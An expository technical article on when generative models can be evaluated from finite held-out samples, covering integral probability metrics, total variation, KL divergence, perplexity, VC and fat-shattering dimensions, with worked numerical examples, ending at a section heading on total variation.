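# Evaluating generative models from finite samples: integral probability metrics, KL divergence and perplexity

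## What it means to evaluate a generative model from a finite sample

A generative model is a program that produces new outputs, such as documents, images or protein structures, by drawing them at random from a probability distribution. This distribution gives every possible whole output a probability, perhaps zero, and each run of the program is one draw. Developers train the model on real data, hoping that its distribution ends up close to the true distribution that the real data come from. The model's distribution is usually written q and the true distribution q*. Evaluating the model means finding out how close q is to q*.

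The evaluator doesn't know q* and has only a finite number of draws from it. What the evaluator can learn from them depends on how closeness to q* is measured. With enough draws, the evaluator can estimate some measures to any accuracy. Others permit only a rough ranking of two models. For a few, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence that underlies the usual score for language models (perplexity), no number of draws guarantees even a rough ranking.

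A language model fits this description even though it writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, as Gao, Sun and Su (2025) set out in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*. If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text has probability 0.01. For a full page, the product is so small that people work with its logarithm.

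### Why test error settles the matter for classifiers

Most machine learning evaluation splits the data into a training set and a test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presenting the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that "anything goes on the training set"; models are then ranked on the test set. This works only if the test set stays independent of the model. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, lets contestants check their progress repeatedly against one holdout set, then computes the final ranking on a separate set that it uses only once. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) used this design to study how much the repeated checking distorts results.

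Splitting the data into training and test sets is nearly all one needs to evaluate a classifier, a program that assigns labels. Each test photograph has a correct label, so the error rate is an average of zeros for correct answers and ones for mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, shows that about 18,400 test photographs are enough to put the measured error within one percentage point of the true error with 95% confidence. This sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the classifier's design, provided that nobody used those photographs to build the classifier.

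Unlike a classifier, a generative model has no answer key. Gao and colleagues stress that the distribution of its outputs should match the distribution of the data, and no single output can show whether it does. A program that writes an excellent poem may write the same poem every time. The number of possible outputs is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 passages of 100 tokens, so a million held-out passages cover practically none of them, and a model can differ from the true distribution where the sample has no points. People also disagree about what to measure, whereas in classification everybody accepts the error rate. Even a measure that everyone accepted might be impossible to estimate from any finite sample.

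### Estimable, strongly evaluable, weakly evaluable

*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, April 2026) distinguishes three things that people often conflate when they talk about "metrics". A metric is a number that depends on the candidate model and the true distribution, so the evaluator can't compute it directly. A score is a number that the evaluator computes from the candidate model and the held-out sample. An evaluation algorithm takes two candidates and the held-out sample and outputs one of the two as the better. Any score gives an evaluation algorithm that outputs the candidate with the lower score and breaks ties with a coin toss.

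A metric f is estimable if there are a score s and a sample-size function m(ε, δ) with the following property. For every error ε and every failure probability δ between 0 and 1, for every true distribution and every candidate model, a held-out sample of at least m(ε, δ) independent draws gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|s(q, sample) − f(q, q*)| ≤ ε.

The other definition concerns choosing between models. For a number c of at least 1, the metric f is c-weakly evaluable if there are an evaluation algorithm and a sample-size function such that, for every ε and δ, every true distribution and every pair of candidates, a large enough sample gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

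f(chosen model, q*) ≤ c · f(other model, q*) + ε.

When c = 1 the metric is strongly evaluable. When no c works, however large, the metric is not weakly evaluable.

Suppose that c = 3, ε = 0.01, and one model lies at distance 0.10 from the truth. If the other lies at 0.25, the algorithm may output it, because 0.25 is below 3 × 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.31. If the other lies at 0.35, the algorithm must output the nearer one, apart from the small failure probability. Under strong evaluability with the same ε, the algorithm would have to output the nearer model in both cases, because it could output either one only if their distances differed by at most 0.01.

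The order of the "for every" clauses makes the definition demanding. The sample size depends only on ε and δ (and on c, for weak evaluability), so the evaluator must choose one number that works for every truth and all candidates before learning anything about them. Ordinary statistical consistency is a much weaker requirement. If the possible outputs form a list, even an infinite one, then for any fixed q* the frequencies in the sample approach the true probabilities as the sample grows, and a large enough sample will give an accurate estimate of nearly any bounded distance. But the size needed depends on q*, which the evaluator does not know, so someone with 10,000 documents cannot tell whether that is enough.

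The definitions describe what a held-out sample can establish even if q* is the worst case for that sample size. It seems fair to object that real distributions are not chosen this way, but an evaluator who relies on that objection is adding an assumption about q*. The sample generally cannot confirm this assumption, because the problem usually lies in outputs too rare to appear in it.

Estimability implies strong evaluability, and the proof takes a few lines. Compute the score of both candidates on a sample large enough that each score is within ε/2 of its metric, with failure probability δ/2 each. With probability at least 1 − δ both scores are that accurate. Suppose that the first candidate has the lower score. Then

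f(q₁, q*) ≤ s(q₁) + ε/2 ≤ s(q₂) + ε/2 ≤ f(q₂, q*) + ε,

and this is the inequality in the definition with c = 1.

In April, Aiyer and colleagues left open whether every evaluable metric is also estimable. Read literally, the definitions allow a contrived counterexample, a "metric" that ignores the candidate and equals 1 if q* gives some particular output any probability at all, and 0 if not. Two models always tie under this metric, so any algorithm ranks them correctly. But its value is not estimable, because no finite sample can distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one. The two notions can differ because a metric may contain a part that is the same for every candidate, which affects the value but not the ranking. For bounded integral probability metrics, a large family defined below, there is no such difference. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026),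 a follow-up from May, proves that each of them is either estimable or weakly evaluable with no factor better than 3.

### A certificate or a ranking

The two kinds of definition meet different needs. A hospital that wants to replace patient records with synthetic ones needs a certificate that the model is within, say, 0.05 of the true distribution. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs only a ranking. Estimability gives both, since the score plus ε is an upper limit on the distance. Strong evaluability gives only a ranking, and the better model may still be far from the true distribution. For example, if the two distances are 0.80 and 0.90, the algorithm correctly outputs the model at 0.80.

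Weak evaluability guarantees less than either, but if one candidate matches the truth exactly, its distance is zero and the algorithm must output a model within ε of the truth, whatever c is. The guarantee weakens as the better candidate gets farther from the truth. If c = 3 and the metric never exceeds 1, any output satisfies the guarantee once the better candidate is at distance one third or more.

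### The metrics and the scores

Suppose a model writes computer programs, and a test function gives each program a 1 if it runs and a 0 if it does not. If 92% of real programs run and 75% of the model's do, the averages differ by 0.17, which is one crude measure of the model's distance from the truth. An integral probability metric, or IPM, uses many test functions at once. Fix a class of them, and take the largest difference that any member yields:

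d(q, q*) = the maximum, over test functions f in the class, of |average of f under q − average of f under q*|.

(Strictly, this is a supremum, since an infinite class may approach its largest value without reaching it.) A richer class can separate more models from the true distribution, but the distance it defines is harder to estimate from a sample. The VC dimension measures this richness for yes/no tests, and the fat-shattering dimension measures it for tests with graded answers.

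Total variation (TV) is the IPM whose class contains every function with values from 0 to 1. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that q and q* give to the same set of outputs. It also equals half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute differences between q and q*.

Wasserstein-1 (W1) needs a notion of distance between outputs, and its class consists of the functions that change no faster than that distance. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) explains an equivalent picture, in which the two distributions are piles of dirt and W1 is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, with work measured as the amount moved times the distance. A model that misplaces probability onto nearly identical outputs has a small W1, though its TV may be as large as 1.

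Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a class of smooth functions that a kernel generates, a kernel being a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two outputs are. The maximum then has a closed form, with x and x′ drawn from the model and y and y′ from the truth:

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y).

MMD measures how much the similarity within each distribution exceeds the similarity across them. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with squared distance, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But its value depends on the kernel's width, which the evaluator has to choose, and Bischoff and colleagues point out that MMD shrinks towards zero if the width is very small or very large.

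The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is not an IPM. It compares the probabilities themselves, output by output:

KL(q* ‖ q) = the average, over outputs x drawn from q*, of log( q*(x) / q(x) ).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is the data distribution and Q is the model, has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that can really happen. It is also asymmetric. Giving probability to impossible outputs increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for the possible ones.

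The cross-entropy is the average of −log q(x) over the same draws from q*. Both cross-entropy and KL divergence are metrics in the sense above because they involve q*. The corresponding score is the log loss, the average of −log q(x) over the held-out sample. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, so it ranks models in the same order. Aiyer and colleagues define perplexity with one whole document as the unit. Published perplexities for language models usually use the log loss per token instead, which changes the scale but not the ranking, as long as all the models split the text into the same tokens.

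An example with only three possible outputs and two candidate models, A and B, shows how these numbers relate. The logarithms are natural.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | TV | KL | Cross-entropy | Its exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.898 | 2.45 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.152 | 1.049 | 2.86 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.046 | 0.944 | 2.57 |

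For model A, the TV is half of 0 + 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.09. Its KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.60/0.60) + 0.3 × log(0.30/0.39) + 0.1 × log(0.10/0.01), which is 0 − 0.079 + 0.230 ≈ 0.152. The KL is large mainly because A gives output 3 a tenth of its true probability. This is only a small amount of misplaced mass, so A is closer than B in TV, but B is closer in KL by a factor of three. Both rankings are correct because TV and KL define closeness differently, so the evaluator has to choose which definition to use.

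The perplexity of an actual sample depends on which outputs are drawn. If ten held-out draws split 6, 3 and 1, the perplexities are the values in the last column, 2.86 for A and 2.57 for B. But ten draws miss output 3 altogether about 35% of the time. A split of 7, 3 and 0 gives A a perplexity of 1.90 and B one of 2.30, which reverses the order. B scores better whenever output 3 appears, and A scores better in almost every sample where it does not.

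### The part of KL that nobody can measure

In each row of the table, subtracting the KL divergence from the cross-entropy leaves 0.898 (give or take rounding). Splitting the logarithm of the ratio shows why:

KL(q* ‖ q) = cross-entropy(q*, q) − entropy(q*),

where the entropy of the truth is the average of −log q*(x) under q* itself. With three outputs and a known truth this is easy arithmetic. For real text the entropy is out of reach because q* is unknown, as Lascarides tells students in lecture slides at Edinburgh; experiments in which people guess how a text continues give only an upper bound on it. So a language model with a log loss of 1.049 might be very close to perfect or quite far from it, depending on how unpredictable the language is. A log loss cannot serve as a certificate.

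A held-out sample is better suited to ranking models by KL divergence. The entropy of the true distribution q* is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract model 1's KL divergence from model 2's. This leaves the average of log q₁(x) − log q₂(x) under q*, which we can estimate by averaging over the held-out sample. Gao and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, give a confidence interval for it, and show that, among the smooth members of a broad family called f-divergences, KL is the only one for which the unknown term cancels. Measuring a single KL divergence is far harder. Given n draws from each distribution in d dimensions, the best possible error shrinks only like n^(−2/d), so halving the error in twenty dimensions takes about a thousand times as many draws.

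They applied the method to two versions of an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The generator makes a picture by removing noise, in 50 steps in one version and 100 in the other. The 100-step version scored higher by 17.02 units of log-probability per image, with a 90% interval from 16.63 to 17.40. This clearly ranks the two versions but doesn't measure how far either is from the true distribution of photographs.

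This is compatible with the proof by Aiyer and colleagues that KL is not even weakly evaluable, because evaluability requires a single sample size that works for every truth and every pair of models. Gao and colleagues instead fix a truth and a pair of models, assume that the difference in log-probabilities has finite variance, and show that the interval becomes reliable as the sample grows. The sample size needed depends on the truth and the models, and no single size works for all of them. The three-output example illustrates this, because its result depended entirely on whether a rare output appeared in the sample.

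"Generative perplexity", another widely used score, is easily confused with perplexity on held-out data. It is the perplexity of text that the candidate model wrote, measured under a separate, fixed language model, usually GPT-2 Large, as in the set-up that *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes. The calculation uses no held-out data, so a good value means that the text is predictable under GPT-2. The score does not measure closeness to q*, and the proofs about perplexity on held-out data do not apply to it.

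### What the evaluator has to know about the candidates

Only the true distribution is unknown to the evaluator. In the definitions of Aiyer and colleagues, the evaluation algorithm receives the two models as complete probability distributions, so it can use the exact probability of any output or set of outputs, with no limit on computing time. Computing the log loss requires only the probability that each candidate assigns to each held-out item. For a language model with public weights, one forward pass per document gives these probabilities.

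Many generators cannot provide the probability of a given output, and Bischoff and colleagues sort models by whether they can. Normalizing flows can, and so can autoregressive models, which include most language models. Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, only produce samples, as do many scientific simulators, such as models of the voltage in a nerve cell. A language model available only through a company's interface may also provide only samples if the interface returns text without probabilities.

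Evaluators then compare two sets of samples. They can estimate a Wasserstein distance by pairing each generated point with a real one to minimize the total distance, and MMD by averaging kernel values over pairs. For images, they usually use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a neural network trained to recognize objects, fit a Gaussian to each set of feature vectors, and compute a Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. Two different image distributions can have identical features, so an FID of zero would not prove that the distributions match. *Beyond Realism* (2026) also ranks generators through their samples, using a protocol called GUIDE that combines four measures on the reasoning that each captures a different property.

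How much an evaluator loses by having only samples from a model depends on the metric. With an estimable IPM, the evaluator loses little. It needs the average of each test function under the candidate model, and it can generate as many outputs as the budget allows to estimate that average. The results that make averages over held-out data reliable also apply to averages over generated data.

An evaluator who has only samples may be unable to estimate total variation distance at all. Take a huge set of possible outputs and split it at random into two halves. One generator draws uniformly from the first half, the other draws uniformly from the second, and the true distribution is identical to one of the two. That generator is at distance 0 from the truth, and the other is at distance 1. An evaluator who knows the generators' probabilities can tell which is which from a single held-out draw,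 because one generator gives it probability zero. An evaluator who has only samples from the generators and the truth will almost never see a repeated output, so nothing links the held-out samples to either generator, and the evaluator can only guess. More draws do not help in general, because for any number of draws the set of outputs can be made large enough that repeats almost never happen.

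## Proofs that a limited set of tests can be measured from a sample

The simplest integral probability metric has one test in its class, such as the test of whether a program runs. The evaluator can work out the test's average under the candidate model. Only its average under the true distribution is unknown, and the held-out sample supplies an estimate of that. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far off the estimate can be. For n independent draws and a test with values from 0 to 1,

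probability that |sample average − true average| > t is at most 2 · exp(−2nt²).

With 10,000 draws, this limit falls to 0.05 at t ≈ 0.0136. Suppose 9,200 of 10,000 real programs run and 75% of the model's programs do. The score is 0.17, and with 95% confidence the true distance lies between 0.156 and 0.184. The inequality holds for every true distribution, so the same sample size works for all of them, which makes the metric estimable.

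Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, a test that half of all outputs pass. It is valid for any distribution on a known finite range but can be quite conservative, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out. For a test that 99.9% of outputs pass, the typical 95% margin on 10,000 draws is about 0.0006, roughly a twentieth of Hoeffding's margin. Some valid intervals are tighter, and *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that one of them, the Gaffke interval, is about as narrow as a valid interval can be once the sample is large.

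### A thousand tests, chosen in advance

With 1,000 yes/no tests, such as whether the program runs, contains a comment or is longer than fifty lines, the IPM is the largest of the 1,000 differences, so all the estimates have to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one estimate is off by t or more is at most the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), which is at most 2,000 · exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 draws, this bound falls to 0.05 at t ≈ 0.023. A million tests would raise the error only to 0.030, because t depends on the number of tests only through its logarithm.

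The evaluator has to write down the 1,000 tests before seeing the sample. To see why, suppose the tests are independent and all worthless, with half of all real outputs passing each one. On 10,000 draws, about seven of the 1,000 sample averages will miss one half by more than 0.0136 through luck alone. Someone who picks the most extreme test from the results and quotes the single-test bound of 0.0136 will almost always be wrong. The bound of 0.023 covers all 1,000 tests together, so it also covers whichever one the person picks afterwards.

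These proofs do not cover a test that someone makes up while reading the held-out sample. The extreme case is the test "is this output one of the 10,000 in the sample?" Every item in the sample passes, so the sample average is 1, but for long texts the true average is practically 0.

### Infinitely many tests

The union bound gives nothing for an infinite class, because the sum of the separate chances grows without limit. Yet some infinite classes are hardly more difficult than a single test. Consider all the tests of the form "is the output shorter than t?", one for every number t. The IPM over this class is the largest gap between the model and the truth in the share of outputs below any given length, a quantity that statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error at all lengths at once. In the two-sided form that *Statistical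 Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses, the error for n draws and failure probability δ is

√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 draws at 95% confidence this is about 0.014, exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for one test.

As Reeve (2024) recounts in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this shape in 1956, Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best constant in 1958, and Massart proved the conjecture in 1990 under a mild condition on the failure probability. Reeve removes that condition. The proof moves the threshold down from long lengths to short ones. Given the number of sample items at or below one threshold, the number at or below a lower one follows a binomial distribution. Reeve uses this to build a positive quantity that starts at 1, grows when the sample has too many short items, and on average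 neither rises nor falls from one threshold to the next. It behaves like a gambler's fortune in a series of fair games, which has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so applying this fact once covers every threshold.

Reeve's version also gives a smaller error bound when nearly all outputs fall on one side of the threshold. For example, take all thresholds that at most 1% of real outputs fall below. With 10,000 draws, there is at most a 5% chance that the sample overstates the share below any of them by more than about 0.0025. The general one-sided bound is 0.012.

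The length tests are easy to measure from a sample because they can produce few patterns of answers. Given two texts of 100 and 200 tokens, a threshold can answer yes for the shorter and no for the longer, but no threshold does the reverse. A class "shatters" a set of points if its tests can produce every possible pattern of yes and no on them, and the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Length thresholds have VC dimension 1. Tests of the form "is the length between a and b?" have dimension 2, because no interval contains the shortest and longest of three texts but leaves out the middle one. A class of 1,000 tests has dimension at most 9, since shattering ten points takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different tests. Tests that compare a weighted sum of 100 numerical features with a cutoff have dimension 101. The class of all yes/no tests on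 an infinite set of outputs has infinite dimension, and its IPM is total variation.

A class of tests has uniform convergence if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size that brings the sample averages of all its tests within ε of their true averages at the same time, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true distribution. For yes/no tests, this is equivalent to a finite VC dimension. The proof that a finite dimension is enough compares the real sample of n points with a hypothetical second sample of the same size. If a test's average on the real sample is far from its true average, it is probably also far from its average on the second sample, so it is enough to show that, with high probability, no test has very different averages on the two samples. This depends only on the 2n drawn points, on which even an infinite class produces a finite number of patterns of answers, and the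 union bound applies again.

The proof needs the number of patterns to be small, and Sauer's lemma guarantees this. On 10,000 points there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible yes/no patterns, but a class of VC dimension 10 can produce fewer than 10³⁵ of them. To bound the chance of a large disagreement for one pattern, the proof pairs up the two samples and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which item belongs to which sample. All the draws come from the same distribution, so the tosses don't change the distribution of the disagreement, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. The chance shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, while the number of patterns grows only like a power of the sample size.

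### From accurate averages to an accurate distance

Let q̂ be the empirical distribution, which gives probability 1/n to each of the n held-out items. Uniform convergence then means that d(q̂, q*), the IPM between the sample and the truth, is small. Aiyer and colleagues take as the score the distance between the candidate model and the sample, s(q) = d(q, q̂). For any test f in the class, moving from the model to the sample and then from the sample to the truth gives

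|average under q − average under q*| ≤ |average under q − average under q̂| + |average under q̂ − average under q*|.

The right-hand side is at most s(q) + d(q̂, q*). This holds for every test, so it holds for the largest difference, and d(q, q*) ≤ s(q) + d(q̂, q*). Swapping the roles of q̂ and q* gives s(q) ≤ d(q, q*) + d(q̂, q*). Together,

|s(q) − d(q, q*)| ≤ d(q̂, q*).

The score differs from the true IPM by at most the IPM between the sample and the true distribution, so uniform convergence makes the IPM estimable from a sample. On the length tests, a model that scores 0.080 on 10,000 held-out documents has a true IPM between 0.066 and 0.094.

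The right-hand side of this inequality doesn't depend on the candidate model, so one good sample can be used to evaluate any number of models, including models tuned on that sample. In a classification contest, repeated checking against one holdout set is a worry because each new classifier adds a new test, namely whether that classifier gets a given photograph wrong. With an IPM, the class of tests stays the same whichever models are evaluated. For example, a model that only replays the 10,000 held-out documents scores 0 on the length tests, and its true distance is at most 0.014 because its lengths are distributed almost exactly as they should be. The model is useless, but no test of length can detect the copying.

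For yes/no tests of VC dimension d, Aiyer and colleagues give a sufficient sample size of order

( d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε².

Doubling the dimension at most doubles the required number of draws, up to constants. When the first term dominates, reducing the error from 0.10 to 0.05 takes about five times as many draws. Results like this omit the constant factor, so they show how the required sample size grows, but an evaluator cannot use them to determine whether 10,000 documents are enough.

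If only N different outputs are possible, no class can shatter more than N points, and every IPM with bounded tests is estimable. In the May paper, Aiyer and colleagues give the sample size needed for error ε as order N/ε². For any test with values from 0 to 1, the difference between its averages under the sample and the true distribution is at most the total variation between them. Adding up the typical error in each output's frequency shows that, with n draws, this total variation is at most ½ · √(N/n) on average. For a model that assigns one of 100 diagnostic codes, 10,000 held-out draws bring this average down to 0.05 or less. The set of 100-token passages is also finite, but it has about 10⁴⁷⁰ members, so the bound is useless and any guarantee has to come from limiting the tests.

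### Tests with graded answers

Many tests return a continuous score. A reward model does this when it rates an answer at 0.7, and so do the tests that define Wasserstein-1, whose values at two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. Counting patterns of high and low values is the wrong way to measure the richness of a class of such tests, because it ignores the size of the differences. For example, the class of all functions with values between 0.50 and 0.51 can produce any pattern of slightly higher and slightly lower values on any set of points, so its richness by this measure is infinite. But two averages of any one of these functions differ by at most 0.01, so an evaluator who needs an accuracy of 0.02 needs no data.

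The fat-shattering dimension ignores differences smaller than a chosen gap γ. A class of tests shatters a set of points at gap γ if each point xᵢ has a threshold rᵢ such that, for every way of marking the points high or low, some test in the class is at least rᵢ + γ/2 at the points marked high and at most rᵢ − γ/2 at those marked low. The dimension at gap γ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters at that gap. (The April paper uses γ for half the gap, so its dimension at γ is the dimension at a gap of 2γ here.) In the example above, the dimension is infinite at gap 0.01 and zero at any larger gap. For yes/no tests and any gap below 1, it equals the VC dimension.

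The next class contains every way of grading a text from 0 to 1 in which the grade never falls as the text gets longer. At gap 0.1, this class shatters ten texts of increasing length. The shortest gets 0 or 0.1, the next 0.1 or 0.2, and so on up to 0.9 or 1, and the grades never fall whichever choices are made. The class can't shatter eleven texts, because each threshold has to be at least 0.1 above the one before it, so its dimension at this gap is 10. At gap 0.01 the dimension is 100. The dimension grows without limit as the gap shrinks, but it is finite at every gap.

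This is the condition that matters. Aiyer and colleagues prove in April that a class of tests with values from 0 to 1 has an estimable IPM if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every gap. The proof is the triangle inequality again, with a theorem of Alon and colleagues from 1997 supplying the uniform convergence. The sample size is of order

( d · log²(4d/ε²) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²,

where d is now the dimension at gap ε/12. So d itself grows as the evaluator asks for more accuracy. For the grades that never fall with length, d is about 12/ε, and the whole expression grows roughly like 1/ε³.

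That is pessimistic for this class. Any grade that never falls with length is a weighted average of yes/no tests of whether the text is at least t tokens long, so the class defines the same IPM as the length thresholds. As before, 10,000 draws are enough to measure it to within 0.014. The dimension gives a guarantee for every class, but a particular class may be much easier to measure than its dimension suggests.

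The May paper proves that if the dimension is finite at every gap above γ, then a large enough sample brings all the averages within γ + ε of the truth at once. The converse also holds. According to Aiyer and colleagues, the error guaranteed by the 1997 theorem was at least 10 times the gap at which the dimension is finite, and Bartlett and Long reduced that factor to about 2 the following year. The new theorem removes the factor. For the same accuracy as in the April formula, d can now be the dimension at a gap of ε/4. This makes d a third as large for the grades that never fall with length. The new sample size still contains some logarithmic factors, and whether they can be removed is an open problem.

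The proof replaces an infinite class with a short list of functions, such that every test in the class is close to some function on the list at every point of the sample. For example, suppose the tests' values span a range of width 1 and γ is 0.2. The proof marks a test as high at a point if its value is at least 0.1 above the middle of the range, low if it is at least 0.1 below, and undecided otherwise. Since the dimension is finite, an earlier theorem about partly undecided patterns gives a fairly short list of complete patterns, which mark every point high or low, such that each test's high and low marks all agree with some pattern on the list. That pattern places the test's value at each point in either the upper or the lower part of the range. Both parts include the undecided zone, so each has width 0.6. Repeating the step gives widths of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, approaching 0.2, and the list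 grows at each step but stays short enough for the union bound. Earlier proofs lost the factor of 2 because they chose the list from the class itself, as a set of tests far apart from one another.

### No fixed list of sample-size formulas

In classification, the number of examples a learner needs to reach error ε is proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε if some classifier in the class makes no mistakes, and to the VC dimension divided by ε² if they all make some. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no similar list of formulas, even a countably infinite one, covers every case for the number of samples needed to estimate an IPM.

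The construction divides the possible outputs into blocks, with N_k outputs in block k. For each block, the class contains every test that assigns either 0 or 1/k to each output in the block and 0 to every output outside it. The largest difference a test can show is therefore 1 in block 1, 0.1 in block 10 and 0.001 in block 1,000.

The IPM over this class is estimable for any block sizes, because the class has a finite dimension at every gap. Take a gap of 0.1. The values of a test on block 11 or beyond never differ by as much as 0.1, so these tests cannot shatter any points at this gap. No test is above zero in two blocks, so a shattered set must lie inside a single block. The dimension at gap 0.1 is therefore the size of the largest of the first ten blocks. The same argument gives a finite dimension at every other gap.

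Within block k, the metric is total variation over N_k outputs, divided by k. To get an error well below 1/k, say 1/(10k), an evaluator has to measure that total variation with an error of a tenth, and the number of draws this takes grows without limit as N_k grows. Given any list of formulas for the number of draws needed at each accuracy, we can choose N₁ so large that the first formula gives too few draws at the accuracy block 1 requires, N₂ so large that the first two formulas give too few at the accuracy block 2 requires, and so on. The i-th formula then gives too few draws at block i and every later block, and therefore at arbitrarily fine accuracies. So every formula on the list fails, although the IPM is estimable.

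This doesn't conflict with the general sample size above, because that expression depends on the dimension at gap ε/12, which can grow at any rate as ε shrinks. The theorem implies that an evaluator who has measured some IPM to within 0.10 cannot infer from this how many samples 0.05 will require. With the blocks, an accuracy of 0.10 might involve ten blocks of modest size, while 0.05 might add an eleventh block larger than any dataset.

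### A single test with no upper limit

All these results assume that the tests are bounded. For one test whose values lie between −B and B, Aiyer and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that the difference in averages is estimable from a sample of order B² · log(1/δ)/ε². If the test is unbounded, they prove that the difference is not even weakly evaluable, whatever the factor c.

If a test has no maximum value, a sample may not be enough to choose the better model. Suppose the test is the length of a text in tokens. Model A always writes texts of 500 tokens. Model B does too, except that one text in a million has 5 billion tokens, so its average length is about 5,500. Suppose also that the true distribution is identical to one of the two models. Then 10,000 held-out draws will all be 500 tokens long with probability 1 if the truth is A and about 99% if it is B. When that happens,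 the evaluation algorithm gets the same input and behaves the same way whichever model is correct, so under at least one of the two possibilities it chooses the wrong model about half the time or more. Allowing the chosen model's distance to be up to c times the best model's distance doesn't help, because the correct model's distance is 0 and the wrong model's is about 5,000 tokens.

A hundred million draws would reveal the difference between this pair, but they would miss a text a thousand times rarer and a thousand times longer, so no sample size works for every pair. In the general proof, the rare output has probability 1/√B and a test value more than B times that of the ordinary output. The difference in averages then grows like √B, while the chance that m draws include the rare output is at most m/√B. The definition requires the evaluator to fix m in advance, and for any m, a large enough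 B makes the difference large and the chance small.

An evaluator who wants a guarantee has to limit the range of values the test can take. If every text has at most a million tokens, Hoeffding's inequality gives the average length to within ten tokens at 95% confidence, but only with about 18 billion draws. Counting every text longer than 2,000 tokens as exactly 2,000 reduces this to about 74,000 draws. However, this changes the metric, so two models that differ only in how far their longest texts exceed 2,000 tokens are rated equally good.

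Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, used rare, extreme values in the same way to prove a classical result about means. They considered any family of distributions on the number line in which every mean is finite, every number is the mean of some member, and mixtures of members are also members. Suppose a test of whether the mean is 0 has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every member whose mean is 0. For any member with mean 5, the family also contains a mixture that replaces one draw in a million, on average, with a draw from a member whose mean is about −5 million. This mixture has mean 0, but a sample of 10,000 draws from it has a 99% chance of containing no replacements. The test therefore raises an alarm almost as often for the mean-5 distribution as for the mixture, which triggers an alarm at most 5% of the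 time. Making the replacements rarer and more extreme closes the remaining gap, so the test has at most a 5% chance of detecting a mean of 5.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that a procedure that covers the true mean 95% of the time for every member of the family must also cover every other number at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the statistician can look at the data and decide when to stop collecting. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also concludes that, without further assumptions, a valid interval for the mean of values unbounded in both directions cannot have finite length.

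The two impossibility results differ in what the statistician knows. In Bahadur and Savage's result, the statistician knows only which family the distribution belongs to. Even if they also know that the mean is either 0 or 5, no sample size is enough to tell reliably which it is. In the theorem of Aiyer and colleagues, the evaluator knows both candidate distributions in full, including the probabilities of rare texts. For any fixed pair with different averages, where the truth is one of the two, enough draws will determine the ranking, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance how many are enough.

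The result on means can be avoided by making assumptions about the data. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual ones: a known range, a limit on the variance, or a condition on how quickly extreme values become rare. It also studies tests that assume only that values are never negative, which is true of text lengths. This weaker assumption allows only a lower limit on the average. If 10,000 real texts all have at least 500 tokens, the true average is at least 499.85 with 95% confidence, because with a lower average the sample would probably have included a shorter text. The sample can't give an upper limit, because it may have missed an extremely long text.

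### Ranking without measuring

With a single test, the evaluator can estimate the distance if the test is bounded, but even a rough ranking is impossible in general if it is unbounded. Ranking and measuring are therefore possible for the same single tests. The May paper proved that, for bounded IPMs, exact ranking is also possible if and only if measuring is. It remains open for which other natural families strong evaluability implies estimability.

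With N possible outputs, every bounded IPM can be estimated from a sample, so the remaining question is how many draws are needed. Ranking two known models requires knowing only which distance is smaller, to within ε, and this could conceivably take far fewer draws than estimating either distance. Aiyer and colleagues ask whether the two numbers of draws are comparable, which is still unsettled, and how the number needed for ranking rises as the factor c falls from 3 to 1.

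## Proofs about total variation and the factor of three

Total variation (TV) allows every test, so if a model's TV from the truth is 0.05, the average of any test on single outputs differs by at most 0.05 between the two. But the class of all tests shatters every set of outputs, so it lacks the uniform convergence that lets us use samples to estimate distances based on smaller classes. No method can estimate TV from a sample, although about 3,000 held-out draws are enough to rank two models roughly.

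### Why no sample can measure total variation

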